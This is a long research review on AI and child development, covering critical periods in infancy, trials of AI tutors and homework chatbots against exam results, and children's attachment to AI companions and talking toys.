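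Tumuklu and Gunsoy studied 85 children who had received an implant or hearing aids before the age of four, and found no link between P1 and the age at fitting. Four of the 26 children in Corina, Blau and colleagues' *Auditory and Visual Electrophysiology of Deaf Children with Cochlear Implants* (2017) had a late P1 despite an early implant and at least eight months of use. Signing made no difference to the children's responses, which counts against the old fear that signing lets vision take over the brain's hearing areas.

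It looks as if a difference of a few months in the first four years has little effect on this measure, while a difference of several years has a large one. The P1 results therefore give no particular reason to operate at seven months rather than twelve. The argument for operating earlier has to come from speech and language, which hearing babies are already learning in those months.

Sharma and Glick also describe a girl who lost hearing in one ear during childhood and received an implant in that ear when she was almost ten. Before the operation, parts of her auditory cortex responded to sight and touch. Afterwards they no longer responded to touch and responded less to sight, and she understood speech very well. This is a single case. Ten was probably not too late for her because she had a working ear and a spoken language throughout.

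### Care, speech sounds and grammar

The strongest human experiment on early deprivation took place in Romania, where the state still kept many young children in institutions, with a few staff on changing shifts looking after large groups. The American researchers Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah began the Bucharest Early Intervention Project there in 2000. They randomly assigned 136 institutionalised children, aged 6 to 31 months, either to foster families whom the project recruited and paid or to the usual care. The authorities often moved children in the second group to families later, and the researchers did not stop them, so the comparison probably understates the effect of foster care.

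Nelson and colleagues' *Cognitive recovery in socially deprived young children* (2007) reported an average IQ at four and a half of 81 in the foster group and 73 in the usual-care group, against 109 for Romanian children who had always lived with their families. On a developmental test a year earlier, children who moved to a foster family before 18 months averaged 94, and those who moved after 30 months averaged 80. The gap in attachment, a young child's bond with the particular people who give comfort, was wider. Smyke and colleagues (2010) found secure attachment in 49% of the fostered children, 18% of the usual-care group and 65% of the family-raised children.

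Random assignment makes it very likely that family care caused the improvement. The evidence on timing is weaker because nobody randomised the age at which a child moved. A child who left at 30 months had also spent longer in the institution than one who left at 18 months, so the data cannot fully separate the effect of age from the effect of longer deprivation.

Patricia Kuhl, a speech scientist at the University of Washington, studied a much narrower ability, telling speech sounds apart. Young babies can hear the differences between the sounds of any language, but in the second half of their first year they get better at those of their own language and worse at most others. For *Foreign-language experience in infancy* (2003), Kuhl, Tsao and Liu brought American nine-month-olds to a laboratory for twelve sessions of about 25 minutes, in which a Mandarin speaker read to them and played with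 them. Afterwards, these babies could tell apart two Mandarin sounds that English does not use, about as well as babies in Taiwan could. Babies who had the same sessions in English did not do nearly as well. Other babies got the Mandarin sessions as video or as sound alone and learned nothing measurable.

Kuhl's recordings could not respond to the child, so her results don't rule out babies learning speech from machines that can. Roseberry, Hirsh-Pasek and Golinkoff (2014) found that two-year-olds learned new verbs from a person on a live video call about as well as from a person in the room, but did not learn them from a recording of someone else's call. *Mutual Sensitivity Between Caregivers Predicts Infant Affective State During Video Chat* reports that joint attention, in which a baby and an adult attend to the same thing and each can guide the other, appears at about nine months both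 in person and on video chat. Well-timed replies therefore seem to be part of what makes a live partner effective, and a talking toy can give them to some extent. Repeating Kuhl's experiment with such a toy would show whether its replies are enough for babies to learn speech.

Grammar stays learnable for much longer. Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker (2018), in *A critical period for second language acquisition*, analysed answers to an online English grammar quiz from 669,498 people. The sample was large enough to separate the effects of a person's current age, the age at which they started English and their years of experience with it. In their model, the ability to learn grammar stays high until about age 17.4 and then drops. Learners still had to start by about 10 to 12 to reach a native level, because mastery takes many years.

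The researchers noted that many people leave school or start work at 17 or 18, so the drop may have social causes. Van der Slik and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data and disputed that the drop comes at one sharp age for every kind of learner. Nearly everyone who took the quiz must have had a first language from infancy, so the results don't show that a deaf child who reaches school age without one can catch up.

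### Why algebra has no such deadline

In *Experience and brain development* (1987), the American neuroscientist William Greenough and two colleagues proposed an explanation for why the timing of some experiences matters. Practically every human child has always had light, language and someone to hold and feed them, so some brain circuits could evolve to depend on these experiences to finish developing. The brain grows a surplus of connections at about the time the experience normally arrives, and the experience determines which ones survive. Greenough called this experience-expectant development. It is efficient, but the selection goes ahead even when the experience is missing or distorted, which is why there is a limited window for the experience.

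Some people first encounter algebra or chess at six, others at forty or never, so no inherited schedule can be tuned to these skills. People learn them by forming and strengthening neural connections when the need arises. Greenough called this experience-dependent development, and it continues for life. Reading is a good test because it was invented too recently for people to have evolved a schedule for learning it. Dehaene and colleagues (2010) scanned 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal, including 22 who had learned to read only as adults, and found that literacy had changed largely the same brain areas in them as in people who learned at school.

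An early start may still help. Gobet and Campitelli (2007) surveyed 104 Argentinian chess players and found that stronger players tended to have started younger. But the advantage is gradual, and some of it may exist because gifted or keen children start sooner.

Schooling also makes timing matter. A nine-year-old who cannot read well is given lessons that require reading, and falls further behind each year even though no critical period in the brain has ended. Wei and Zhou (2026), in *Economics of Skill Formation under Generative AI*, model this kind of cascade and find that the long-run harm of handing mental work to AI is greatest for the youngest children. The model is theoretical and uses no data on children, but the mechanism is plausible and does not depend on a critical period. A child who falls behind this way may still be able to catch up, since a school can teach a twelve-year-old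 to read if it spends the time and money.

John Bruer's *The Myth of the First Three Years* (1999) is the best-known critique of loose claims about critical periods. Bruer, who ran an American foundation that funded research on mind and brain, was responding to journalists and politicians who told parents that babies needed extra stimulation while their synapses, the connections between neurons, were multiplying. He argued that nobody had shown that more synapses make a child more intelligent, and that children keep learning an enormous amount while the number falls. In his view, critical periods concern experiences that almost any home supplies. They are a reason to test babies' eyes and ears early, but they are not evidence that flash cards help. He also pointed out that adult rats, like young ones, grew more synapses when kept in cages full of toys and companions.

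This argument has held up well for children in ordinary homes. The Bucharest results fit it, because those children lacked what Bruer assumed nearly every child gets. The argument weakens the marketing claim that a baby needs an AI tutor before a critical period ends. It equally weakens the case of critics who compare losing a year of essay practice to having an eye sewn shut early in life.

### Does adolescence have a window?

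Warnings about older children usually start from the slow growth of the prefrontal cortex, which people use for planning and self-control. Sensory areas mature first. Association areas, which combine information from many sources, mature later, and the prefrontal cortex is still losing surplus connections and gaining myelin in a person's twenties. In *The criticome as the window of becoming*, Cuenod, Licinio and Do (2026) treat everything from before birth to about 25 as a succession of critical periods that fix culture, taste and even prejudice. They add that 25 is only an approximation and that clinicians should think of plasticity as declining gradually rather than ending at a deadline. If the decline is gradual, it is unclear what deadline the parent of a 14-year-old would face.

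Animal research points to a sensitive period for social experience. Dehorter and Del Pino report that depriving mice of company after weaning alters myelin in the prefrontal cortex. *Non-Cell-Autonomous Factors Implicated in Parvalbumin Interneuron Maturation and Critical Periods* (Gibel-Russo, Benacom and Di Nardo, 2022) places a critical period for social learning at that age. A teenager who spends the day among classmates and confides in an AI companion every evening is much less isolated than those mice. Adolescence may also be a time of recovery. Gunnar and colleagues (2019) found that children adopted from institutions had an unusually weak stress-hormone response, which moved towards normal as they went through puberty.

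### What the 2026 warnings rest on

The leader of a task force on AI and education publicly proposed the term "cognitive stunting" in January 2026 and explained it in Brookings' *Is it time to measure cognitive stunting?* (2026). An adult who hands a task to AI usually has the skill already, while a child who does so may never build it, much as a child who is short of protein may never reach full height. The essay cites a large study that linked heavier AI use to lower critical-thinking scores, especially among the young. This appears to be a 2025 survey by Michael Gerlich, whose youngest group was aged 17 to 25. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the survey's analysis was correlational, so people who think less critically may simply use AI more.

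The essay also cites lower brain activity in people who wrote essays with ChatGPT. This matches a Massachusetts Institute of Technology experiment on 54 adults (Kosmyna et al., 2025). Lower activity is unsurprising when a tool makes a task easier, and it doesn't show that anything failed to develop.

The rest of the essay's case is analogy, and the author is fairly open about this. Paediatricians can detect stunted growth because they have charts of height by age. No equivalent exists yet for thinking, and the author asks whether Congress might help to create one. The proposal is sensible even if the analogy is wrong. An earlier report from the same task force concluded that the risks of generative AI in children's education currently outweigh the benefits. According to Fortune (2026), the report drew on more than 400 studies and on interviews and focus groups with over 500 people in 50 countries.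 But its phrase "cognitive decline" came from participants' descriptions, not from tests of children.

There is less evidence for claims that developmental windows close. Fortune (2026) reported that doctors and other experts had called for a moratorium on AI in schools, citing the fact that the prefrontal cortex is among the last brain regions to mature. *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) describes adolescence as a "critical neuroplasticity period" in which friction with other people trains self-control, and argues that a sympathetic AI removes that friction. It bases this argument on the general theory of desirable difficulties. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) does present evidence of harm in "critical windows", but that evidence concerns fast, fragmented digital media. On AI, it says only that students may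 never develop certain capacities if AI replaces the struggle of learning.

Dana Suskind, an American surgeon who gives deaf children cochlear implants, told Axios (*Chatbots' new job*, 2025) that what children encounter in their early years is "changing the foundational wiring of the human brain". Her concern is understandable, since she has seen what early hearing does for a deaf child. But all early experience changes the brain's wiring, including nursery rhymes, so the question is whether AI changes it for the worse. Prinstein (2025), a psychologist who testified to the US Senate, singled out ages 0 to 6 and roughly 10 to 25 as especially vulnerable. Those ranges cover all of childhood except ages seven to nine, so they give little help to anyone deciding when to be careful.

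There is a little data on AI use and the brain. *Mapping generative AI use in the human brain* (2026) reports that frequent use among Chinese university students is associated with differences in brain structure, and that these differences depend on whether the students use AI for work or for emotional support. The participants were young adults, and the study cannot show whether the AI use or the brain differences came first. Research on earlier tools offers some reassurance. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved pupils' skills. However, a chatbot can do a whole problem for a pupil, while a calculator does only one step.

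### Which uses of AI touch a window

The AI uses that could matter in this way are those that reach a child in about the first three years, when speech sounds, joint attention and attachment are developing. Examples include a voice assistant that answers a one-year-old in place of a parent and a talking toy that occupies much of a toddler's day. The amount of human contact the device replaces is important. The Bucharest children had almost no stable care, which is very different from spending half an hour a day with a toy in a home where people talk to the baby the rest of the time. The kitten result is also limited evidence here, because it concerns competition between the two eyes for one small area of cortex, and nobody has shown that machines and people compete for a baby's neurons in that way.

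Benefits at this age seem unlikely to come from talking to the AI directly. Tiffany Munzer, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan, said in Brookings' 2026 webinar *AI in the Nursery* that well-designed AI characters which ask questions and respond to the answers can improve learning, but that researchers see this mainly from preschool age. The characters in those studies choose from a few prerecorded replies and are not yet on sale. Benefits seem more likely from AI that advises the parent. Afinidata, a service for families in Latin America, uses WhatsApp to send parents simple activities to do with their child. If the parents do them, the child gets more of the human exchange that matters during this window.

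Learning a second language falls somewhere in between. A seven-year-old who practises Spanish with an AI tutor is making good use of a long sensitive period, if the practice works. AI companions might affect teenagers during a sensitive period for social development, if humans have one as mice do.

Most schoolwork has no window of this kind. A twelve-year-old who outsources a year of algebra loses a year of practice and will probably struggle in the next course, but can still learn algebra the next year or as an adult.

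## Do AI tutors build children's skills or take their place?

Pupils have an incentive to let AI do their schoolwork because their marks go up straight away. Any harm to their skills appears later, when they take a test without the AI. Researchers can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same tool depending on whether pupils can use it during the test.

Psychologists distinguish performance, how well someone does during practice, from learning, the change that lasts. In an experiment by Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke (2006), students read a short passage and then either reread it or wrote down what they could remember. The rereaders did better five minutes later, but after a week the students who had practised recalling the passage remembered considerably more. Homework is largely this kind of practice, so a chatbot that supplies the answers improves performance but removes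 much of the learning.

Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that researchers running these trials can choose whether a tool gives pupils answers or hints, but can't control how much of the thinking the pupils then do. One pupil will click through the hints without reading them, and another will take a full solution and check every line.

### Answers or hints

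Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiment on this question, with about a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey. In a 90-minute session, the pupils practised maths problems and then sat a closed-book exam. One group practised as usual, another used a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 that would answer whatever they asked, and a third used the same model instructed to give hints and withhold the solution.

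Fan reports that pupils with the open chatbot did 48% better in practice than pupils without AI and then scored 17% lower in the exam. Pupils with the hint-giving version did 127% better in practice, but their exam scores did not differ detectably from those of pupils without AI. The hints seem to have prevented most of the harm without adding any learning that the exam could detect. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, suggest that some pupils may have lost interest once they realised the tutor would not give them the answer. Pupils who had learned less did not notice, so they had no reason to change how they used the chatbot.

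### What happened in one Chinese county

Bastani's team tested pupils within minutes of their practice. To measure effects over months, researchers have had to follow children who chose their own tools. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) uses school records covering 30 months for 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 (roughly ages 12 to 18) in a county in central China. Almost none used AI in 2022, but about 80% did by June 2025, mostly through general chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek. Schools there collect homework on a digital platform that logs when pupils open and submit each assignment, and pupils sit closed-book exams every month.

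The researchers used difference-in-differences. For a girl who started using AI in March 2024, they took the change in her marks since February and subtracted the change over the same months among pupils who never used AI. This accounts for the two groups starting at different levels, but it assumes that their marks would have moved in parallel without AI.

Within about six months of starting to use AI, pupils' homework scores had risen by 18%, and the time they spent on an assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45. But their monthly exam scores had fallen by 20%. Losses on the entrance exams took about two years to develop fully, reaching 24% for high school and 18% for university. Strömberg and colleagues argue that these losses took longer to appear because entrance exams cover several years of work, including what pupils learned before taking up AI, while monthly exams test recent lessons.

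Lower-secondary pupils lost more on the monthly exams (24%) than upper-secondary pupils (17%). Pupils who started with high marks lost more than those who started with low marks, and boys lost slightly more than girls. The losses were largest in politics and geography and smallest in Chinese. Pupils who used AI for up to an hour a week lost 5%, and those who used it for five hours or more lost 30%.

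The time logs suggest that pupils were outsourcing homework to AI. Pupils without AI generally needed at least 50 minutes for an assignment. Among pupils who had used AI for more than five months, 81% took less than 50 minutes, and they got high homework marks but very poor exam marks. The users who still took 50 to 65 minutes did about as well in exams as non-users who took the same time.

The 20% fall in users' exam scores is harder to explain, because the homework time they saved was only 5–6% of their study week. The economists suggest that pupils who outsource weekend assignments probably outsource smaller weekday tasks too, and that pupils who skip practice get less out of the next lesson. Both ideas are plausible, but the school records can't confirm either.

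Nobody stepped in. A teacher usually sees only one subject, where a fall of this size is not rare. Parents could see the whole drop, but it was gradual, and the homework looked better than ever. A parent who wants to check can ask a child to redo two of last week's problems without a phone.

### How far to trust the Chinese results

The starting dates come from pupils' memories, collected in a June 2025 survey that the local education bureau ran and teachers sent out through class chat groups. Teachers told pupils to look up the registration dates in their apps, but nobody checked whether they did. If many pupils had given dates that were too late, their marks would appear to fall before they started using AI, and the data show no such fall. Dates that were too early, for example from pupils who registered and then did little, would make the harm seem to arrive more slowly than it did. Some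 pupils may also have denied using AI because the survey came from a teacher, which would put AI users in the comparison group and probably make the loss look smaller.

The pupils in the comparison group, who did not use AI, may also be unusual in ways that do not appear in the records. By the end, they were only about a fifth of all pupils, and they were avoiding a tool that most of their classmates used. But they closely resembled users in family background and earlier marks, and the two groups' average exam scores differed by only about 0.2% before adoption. The estimate also barely changed when the economists added pupils who had not yet started using AI to the comparison group.

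These checks can't rule out the influence of other events that coincided with taking up AI. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes gives the example of parents who move away for work, which is common in parts of China. A parent's absence could both lead a child to use a chatbot and lower the child's marks. Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five pupils who were not using AI saw their marks fall by more than 20% over six months. Demombynes accepts that such events can't account for the whole effect but thinks the true effect could be somewhat smaller.

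The monthly exam loss is very large, at 1.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely pupils' marks are spread). That would take a pupil from the middle of a group of 100 to about eighth from the bottom. By comparison, the best one-to-one tutoring by people raises marks by a third of a standard deviation or more. The loss is so large partly because an average over seven to nine subjects varies less between pupils than a mark in one subject does. For maths alone, the loss is 0.84 standard deviations, which is still large. In percentage terms it is close to the 17% that Bastani's team found, which makes it more credible. But the result comes from a single county, and researchers need to repeat the study elsewhere before anyone relies on the exact figure.

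The evidence on entrance exams is weaker. Pupils sit each of these exams only once, so the economists couldn't check whether the scores of users and non-users had followed the same trend before the users took up AI. Across all users, including recent ones, the average loss was 5–7%. The 18% and 24% figures apply only to pupils who had started at least two years earlier, when few used AI. Early starters also tended to be stronger pupils, and stronger pupils lost more on the monthly exams too.

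Commentators disagree about what the study implies for careful users. According to the education writer Benjamin Riley, The Economist took it to mean that AI helps pupils who use it intelligently. Riley objects in *the 50 percent problem* that this reading compares pupils with equal homework time, when homework time is what AI changes. He has a point, because users chose how long to spend on homework after they had taken up AI, and those who kept working may have had stricter parents. But he overstates the problem when he writes that half of all pupils outsourced their homework completely. The paper gives that figure for AI users with more than five months' experience, and 34% for AI users overall. Among the fifth or so of experienced users who kept up their homework time, the data show little harm and no gain in exams.

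American data also point to outsourcing. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, used ten years of logs from ALEKS, a maths program from McGraw Hill, where four of the five authors work. They compared word problems, which a pupil can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require working directly on the screen. In the roughly three years after ChatGPT came out, time spent on word problems fell by 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, relative to graph problems. No such gap appeared in supervised college placement tests, where students can't easily use AI.

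The researchers could measure lasting knowledge only for college students. In supervised tests, these students' odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A student who previously had a 60% chance of answering correctly would now have about a 53% chance. The true fall in odds could be anywhere from 2% to 44%.

Younger pupils lost more in the Chinese study but changed their habits less in the American ALEKS data. The two results are not directly comparable, because the American figures average over every child on the platform, including those who never open a chatbot, while the Chinese figures cover only users. Teachers in the Chinese county also told the economists that older pupils did more of their work under supervision.

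### Tutors that coach

Khanmigo, the Khan Academy tutor that holds back answers, has had the longest trial. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied daily remedial maths sessions, with a teacher present, in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two school years. They randomly chose which grades in each school would use Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades continued their usual remedial work, which often included maths software without a chatbot.

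Pupils in the Khanmigo grades gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, enough to move a pupil up two or three places in a ranking of 100. For pupils who took part for the whole of the second year, the estimated gain is 0.14. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, calls this "the number I want to anchor on" in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. The 0.14 figure is an upper estimate if pupils who left the sessions kept some of the benefit. Based on earlier research on Khan Academy without the AI tutor, the same amount of practice would produce about the same gain, so the tutor may have added little.

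Although 96% of pupils tried the AI tutor Khanmigo at least once, the typical pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. About 39% of messages were bare answers to the tutor's own questions, and another 24% were clicks on ready-made prompts. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Some pupils asked for the answer. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but the amount pupils wrote did not detectably change.

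A companion experiment in the same district better isolates the AI's effect. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues gave more than 6,000 middle-school pupils a single lesson on a maths practice program and randomly switched its AI tutor on or off. Pupils with the tutor completed fewer questions and took longer over each one, but after a mistake they were more likely to get the next attempt right. On a test a week later, they scored about three percentage points higher on one type of question they had practised. This gain was only marginally statistically significant, and it appeared when the program also required three correct answers in a row before a pupil could move on. The rule matters because a pupil who copies one answer still has to solve the next question.

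*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a British trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. When a pupil got a maths question wrong, the platform gave them a pre-written hint, a text chat with a human tutor, or a chat in which Google's LearnLM model drafted the replies and a human tutor checked each one before the pupil saw it. Tutors approved 76% of the drafts with at most a couple of characters changed, and a later review found five factual errors in 3,617 messages.

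On the first question of the next topic, pupils who had chatted with LearnLM answered correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for those who had a human tutor and 56.2% for those who got hints. The advantage over hints is solid, but the advantage over human tutors could be due to chance, since the uncertainty range runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. Google and Eedi, which owns the platform, ran the trial. Tutors who rewrote LearnLM's drafts were most often adjusting the pace, because pupils became exasperated when it kept asking questions. Oreopoulos and Low add that the platform presented the tutor as human, which may have made pupils more willing to reply.

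The newest of these trials has a larger effect but weaker data. Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, tested Medly, which sets pupils exam-style science questions and marks their written answers. Using it for about half an hour a week over four weeks raised pupils' scores by 0.33 standard deviations compared with revising the same topic in their own way. However, 31% of pupils never took the final test, and the dropout rate was higher in the comparison group. The test was also short, and the researchers built it themselves around the syllabus.

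### Children under eleven

Far less is known about younger children, and none of the strong studies in Fesler and colleagues' review covered them. In the ALEKS logs, the time ten- and eleven-year-olds spent on word problems did not detectably change up to the autumn of 2025, perhaps because adults still controlled their access to chatbots.

Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) describes a recent trial in two American school districts, where researchers randomly assigned pupils to use an AI reading tutor alone or alongside a person who encouraged them. Schools aimed for two half-hour sessions a week, but according to LA School Report, pupils averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other. Oreopoulos and Low describe what appears to be the same trial, in elementary schools, and report that the human helpers increased use without improving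 reading. Both groups had the AI tutor, so the results can't show whether it works better than an ordinary book.

In Ghana, pupils in grades 3 to 9 took part in a trial of Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp. Two sessions a week produced a gain of about 0.36 standard deviations, but the sessions were on top of normal lessons, so pupils also spent more time on maths.

The most encouraging results for very young children involve listening to stories. Ying Xu and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 117 children aged three to six to hear a story from an adult or a voice agent, with or without questions during the story. Children understood the story better when they were asked questions, and the agent's questions worked about as well as the adult's. However, the agent used a prepared script, and the experiment covered a single reading. It doesn't show whether a year of such stories would help a child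 learn to read, or what would happen if parents read aloud less because the agent was there.

Microsoft (2025) reviewed the evidence on generative AI and learning and advises against introducing the technology before students master the basics of a subject. Those basics are most of what school teaches a seven-year-old. Microsoft sells AI to schools, so the advice runs somewhat against its interests.

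### Why the results differ

The trials differ in what the AI would do for a pupil, which adults were present, and how long the researchers watched.

| Study | How pupils used the AI | Length | Result without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, open chatbot | In class, with answers on request | One session at a time | 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, hints only | In class, with solutions withheld | One session at a time | No detectable difference |
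| Strömberg and colleagues | Mostly at home, with tools they chose | Up to 30 months | 20% lower |
| Oreopoulos and Low | In daily sessions with a teacher | Two school years | Slightly higher |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues | In one lesson, with help after mistakes | Test a week later | Slightly higher on one task |
| LearnLM Team and Eedi | In class, with a human checking each message | About two months | At least as good as with human tutors |
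| Harrison and colleagues | As set revision, with marked answers | Four weeks | Higher |

Withholding answers helps only if the pupil can't easily get them elsewhere. Strömberg and colleagues point out that China already has tutoring tools that coach, often free or nearly so, but most pupils use general chatbots anyway. A parent who picks a well-designed tutor may therefore see little benefit if the child also has ChatGPT on a phone. For the same reason, parents can't infer much about unsupervised homework from good results in a supervised classroom.

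Supervision in Tennessee got pupils to practise for about 30 minutes a week, much more than most children do on such software by choice, but it did not get them to ask the tutor questions. Incentives probably matter more for getting pupils to ask. When homework marks count, the quickest way to a good mark is to get the correct answer from any source, and Riley says pupils tell him they feel foolish doing honest work while their classmates get higher marks. Closed-book tests and rules like three in a row reward pupils who understand the material.

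How pupils use a tool also matters. Fan describes an experiment with 211 people in which access to an AI assistant raised scores by 0.27 standard deviations on a later test taken without it. The gains were concentrated among those who had asked it to explain ideas, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it. Because participants chose how to use the assistant, those who asked for explanations may have been better learners to begin with.

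The comparison group also accounts for some of the differences. Demombynes cites a Nigerian trial of AI tutoring with a gain of 0.31 standard deviations, about as large as Medly's. In the two Tennessee studies, many or all of the comparison pupils had maths software without AI, and the gains were much smaller. Much of an AI tutor's effect may come from structured practice, which cheaper software also provides.

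Short trials can miss a loss that takes six months to appear, but pupils or teachers may learn to limit the damage over time. In China, the loss after five months of AI use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% by June 2025. Riley is less hopeful, because the AI agents that companies now market to students can complete whole tasks for them.

A journal has also retracted a meta-analysis of 51 studies that had reported large learning gains from ChatGPT, according to NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado.

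### What nobody has measured

No one has followed a child who grew up with an AI tutor from the first years of school. The ALEKS logs go back ten years, but for school pupils they record only time spent on problems, and the Chinese study tracked exam marks for two and a half years at most. Almost all the outcomes measured are marks in school subjects. The Chinese entrance exams come closest to testing reasoning, since a maths question may combine algebra and geometry without indicating which method to use. But researchers have not tested whether heavy users become worse at judging or writing an argument, or whether they give up sooner on a difficult problem at 20. The Chinese economists suspect that outsourcing weakens the ability to sustain effort, but they did not measure it.

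Researchers also lack trials that randomly give some children a general chatbot to use at home for a year, although many parents face the choice of whether to allow one. Fesler and colleagues found few strong studies of the effects on children's emotional and social development. The Chinese records don't show whether pupils recover after they stop using AI.

Fan proposes linking pupils' chat records, with their consent, to tests they take later without AI. This would show which habits are associated with lasting skill, but it would still be hard to tell whether the habits cause the skill. Fan therefore also wants to vary at random whether the AI gives answers, hints or feedback. Companies that run general chatbots already have the chat records but not the test results.

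## What happens when children form bonds with AI companions and talking toys?

Exams can show that a pupil has learned less than expected, but no equivalent test exists for friendship. Researchers who study AI companions mostly ask children how they feel, and they repeatedly find that lonely and unhappy children use these systems more than others do. As with signing and speech in the implant studies, the cause is unclear: loneliness and unhappiness could lead children to use AI companions more, or using them more could make children lonelier and unhappier.

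### How a bond forms

Children readily treat machines as if they were people. *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (Oh, Namvarpour and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of toys that simulated emotions, remembered what children had told them and tailored later replies to it. The children saw the toys as social beings even when the replies were not what they expected. According to media equation theory, adults also apply social expectations to technology that communicates like a person, even when they know it isn't one.

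The video-call experiments suggested that well-timed replies matter a great deal for babies. In *Policy guardrails needed as babies around the world begin to interact*, Roche, Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues (2025) suspect that an AI that gives such replies could trick a baby, though they say nobody knows how this would shape the baby's brain.

Older children also respond to being remembered. *The risky new world of tech's friendliest bots* (Firmino and Vosloo, 2025) discusses more than 100 companion apps that Firmino spent a year researching. Companions can recall personal details, send the first message, share "selfies" and describe their own emotions. If a girl says on Monday that she is dreading a swimming lesson, a companion might message her on Wednesday to ask how it went and say it had been worried. It would be natural for her to feel that someone had been thinking about her.

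Companions also approve of almost everything and are always available. *Human 2.0?* notes that they have no mood changes, conflicts or competing demands. This seems to suit teenagers. *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 2,850 chatbot users aged 13 to 17 in the United States, Brazil and France. At least two-thirds called a chatbot they often used "warm", and three-quarters of the American and French teenagers called it nonjudgmental.

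A chatbot's wording can affect how much children trust it. *I am here for you* (2025) describes an experiment in which 284 children aged 11 to 15 and their parents read two versions of a chatbot's reply to an everyday social problem. One version used warm, first-person language, while the other made clear that it came from an AI and gave only information. The children more often preferred the warm version and trusted it more, although they found both about equally helpful. Parents were more likely than their children to prefer the plain version. The children who preferred the warm version tended to have more stress and anxiety and weaker relationships with family and friends. They read transcripts rather than chatting themselves, but the result suggests that chatbots that express a bond with the user appeal most to the children who have the least support elsewhere.

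### What people teach by being difficult

When two nine-year-olds fall out over the rules of a game, they have to find a way to make up, perhaps by apologising or by pretending that nothing happened. An AI companion never makes a child do this. The psychologist Thao Ha, interviewed for ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026), describes teenagers' emotionally charged interactions with friends, partners and family as building blocks for later relationships. Roche and colleagues make a similar point about toddlers, who deal with doting parents but also with older siblings who will not give way. Small children need to encounter difficult emotions, including other people's, to learn to manage their own.

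This is plausible, but it applies only if the companion takes the place of people. A boy who argues with his brother all afternoon still experiences disagreement, even if he then talks to a chatbot for twenty minutes. Constant agreement is also a design choice, and a company could build a companion that disagrees with a child or sends them off to find a friend.

### Talking toys and children under five

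In March 2026, Cambridge researchers published the first systematic study of generative AI toys and children up to age five. Emily Goodacre, Jenny Gibson and their team surveyed early-years educators, then ran focus groups and workshops with practitioners and 19 leaders of children's charities. They also filmed 14 children at London children's centres playing for the first time with Gabbo, a soft toy from Curio Interactive, and interviewed each child and a parent afterwards. The project focused on disadvantaged areas.

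According to the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*, children hugged and kissed Gabbo, an AI toy, and told it they loved it. One suggested a game of hide-and-seek. But Gabbo responded poorly. When a five-year-old said "I love you", it answered, "As a friendly reminder, please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided." When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", it misheard, cheerfully called itself "a happy little bot" and asked what to talk about next. Another three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, but Gabbo said it couldn't open the present and changed the subject. It sometimes mistook a parent's voice for the child's, and several children became visibly frustrated when it didn't seem to listen.

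Goodacre worries that a child may tell the toy about a feeling instead of telling an adult, and then get no comfort from either. Better speech recognition and a better language model would probably fix most of Gabbo's mistakes. But a toy that is good at comforting a sad three-year-old gives the child more reason to go to it instead of a parent, so attachment is likely to remain a problem after the toys' replies improve.

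The study was deliberately small so that the team could watch the children closely. It shows how a few children behaved when they first met one toy, but not whether they would have grown bored with it or come to depend on it by the third month. Children also hug teddy bears that don't talk, and Goodacre acknowledged that the affection might simply reflect vivid imaginations.

Very little other research exists. *A scoping review of children’s play with GenAI toys* screened 346 search results and found seven studies of generative AI toys for children aged five and under. The studies covered AI literacy, toy design and user experience, and offered little to no evidence about development or mental health. In the Cambridge survey, nearly half of the practitioners did not know where to find reliable safety information about AI for young children.

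Goodacre and Gibson want regulators to limit how far toys can affirm friendship with young children, according to The Childhood Trust, the charity that supported the research. They did not recommend a ban. They advise parents to keep such a toy in a shared room, play with it alongside the child, and talk about what it says.

### What surveys of older children show

Bonds are harder to count among older children because definitions vary so much. CSBA reports that in a 2025 survey, 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion and 52% were classed as regular users, but "regular" meant a few times a month or more. Much of the use the survey counted is ordinary play. Robb, one of its authors, shows in a presentation that its definition excluded homework helpers but covered chatting about one's day and role-playing with fictional characters.

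In the largest international survey, most young people who had used AI as a companion also had a strong in-person friendship. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital questioned more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion. Since 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, at least three-quarters of the companion users must have had one. In most countries, young people were more likely to rate their AI companionship as medium than as high or low. Still, the companion users were lonelier than the rest.

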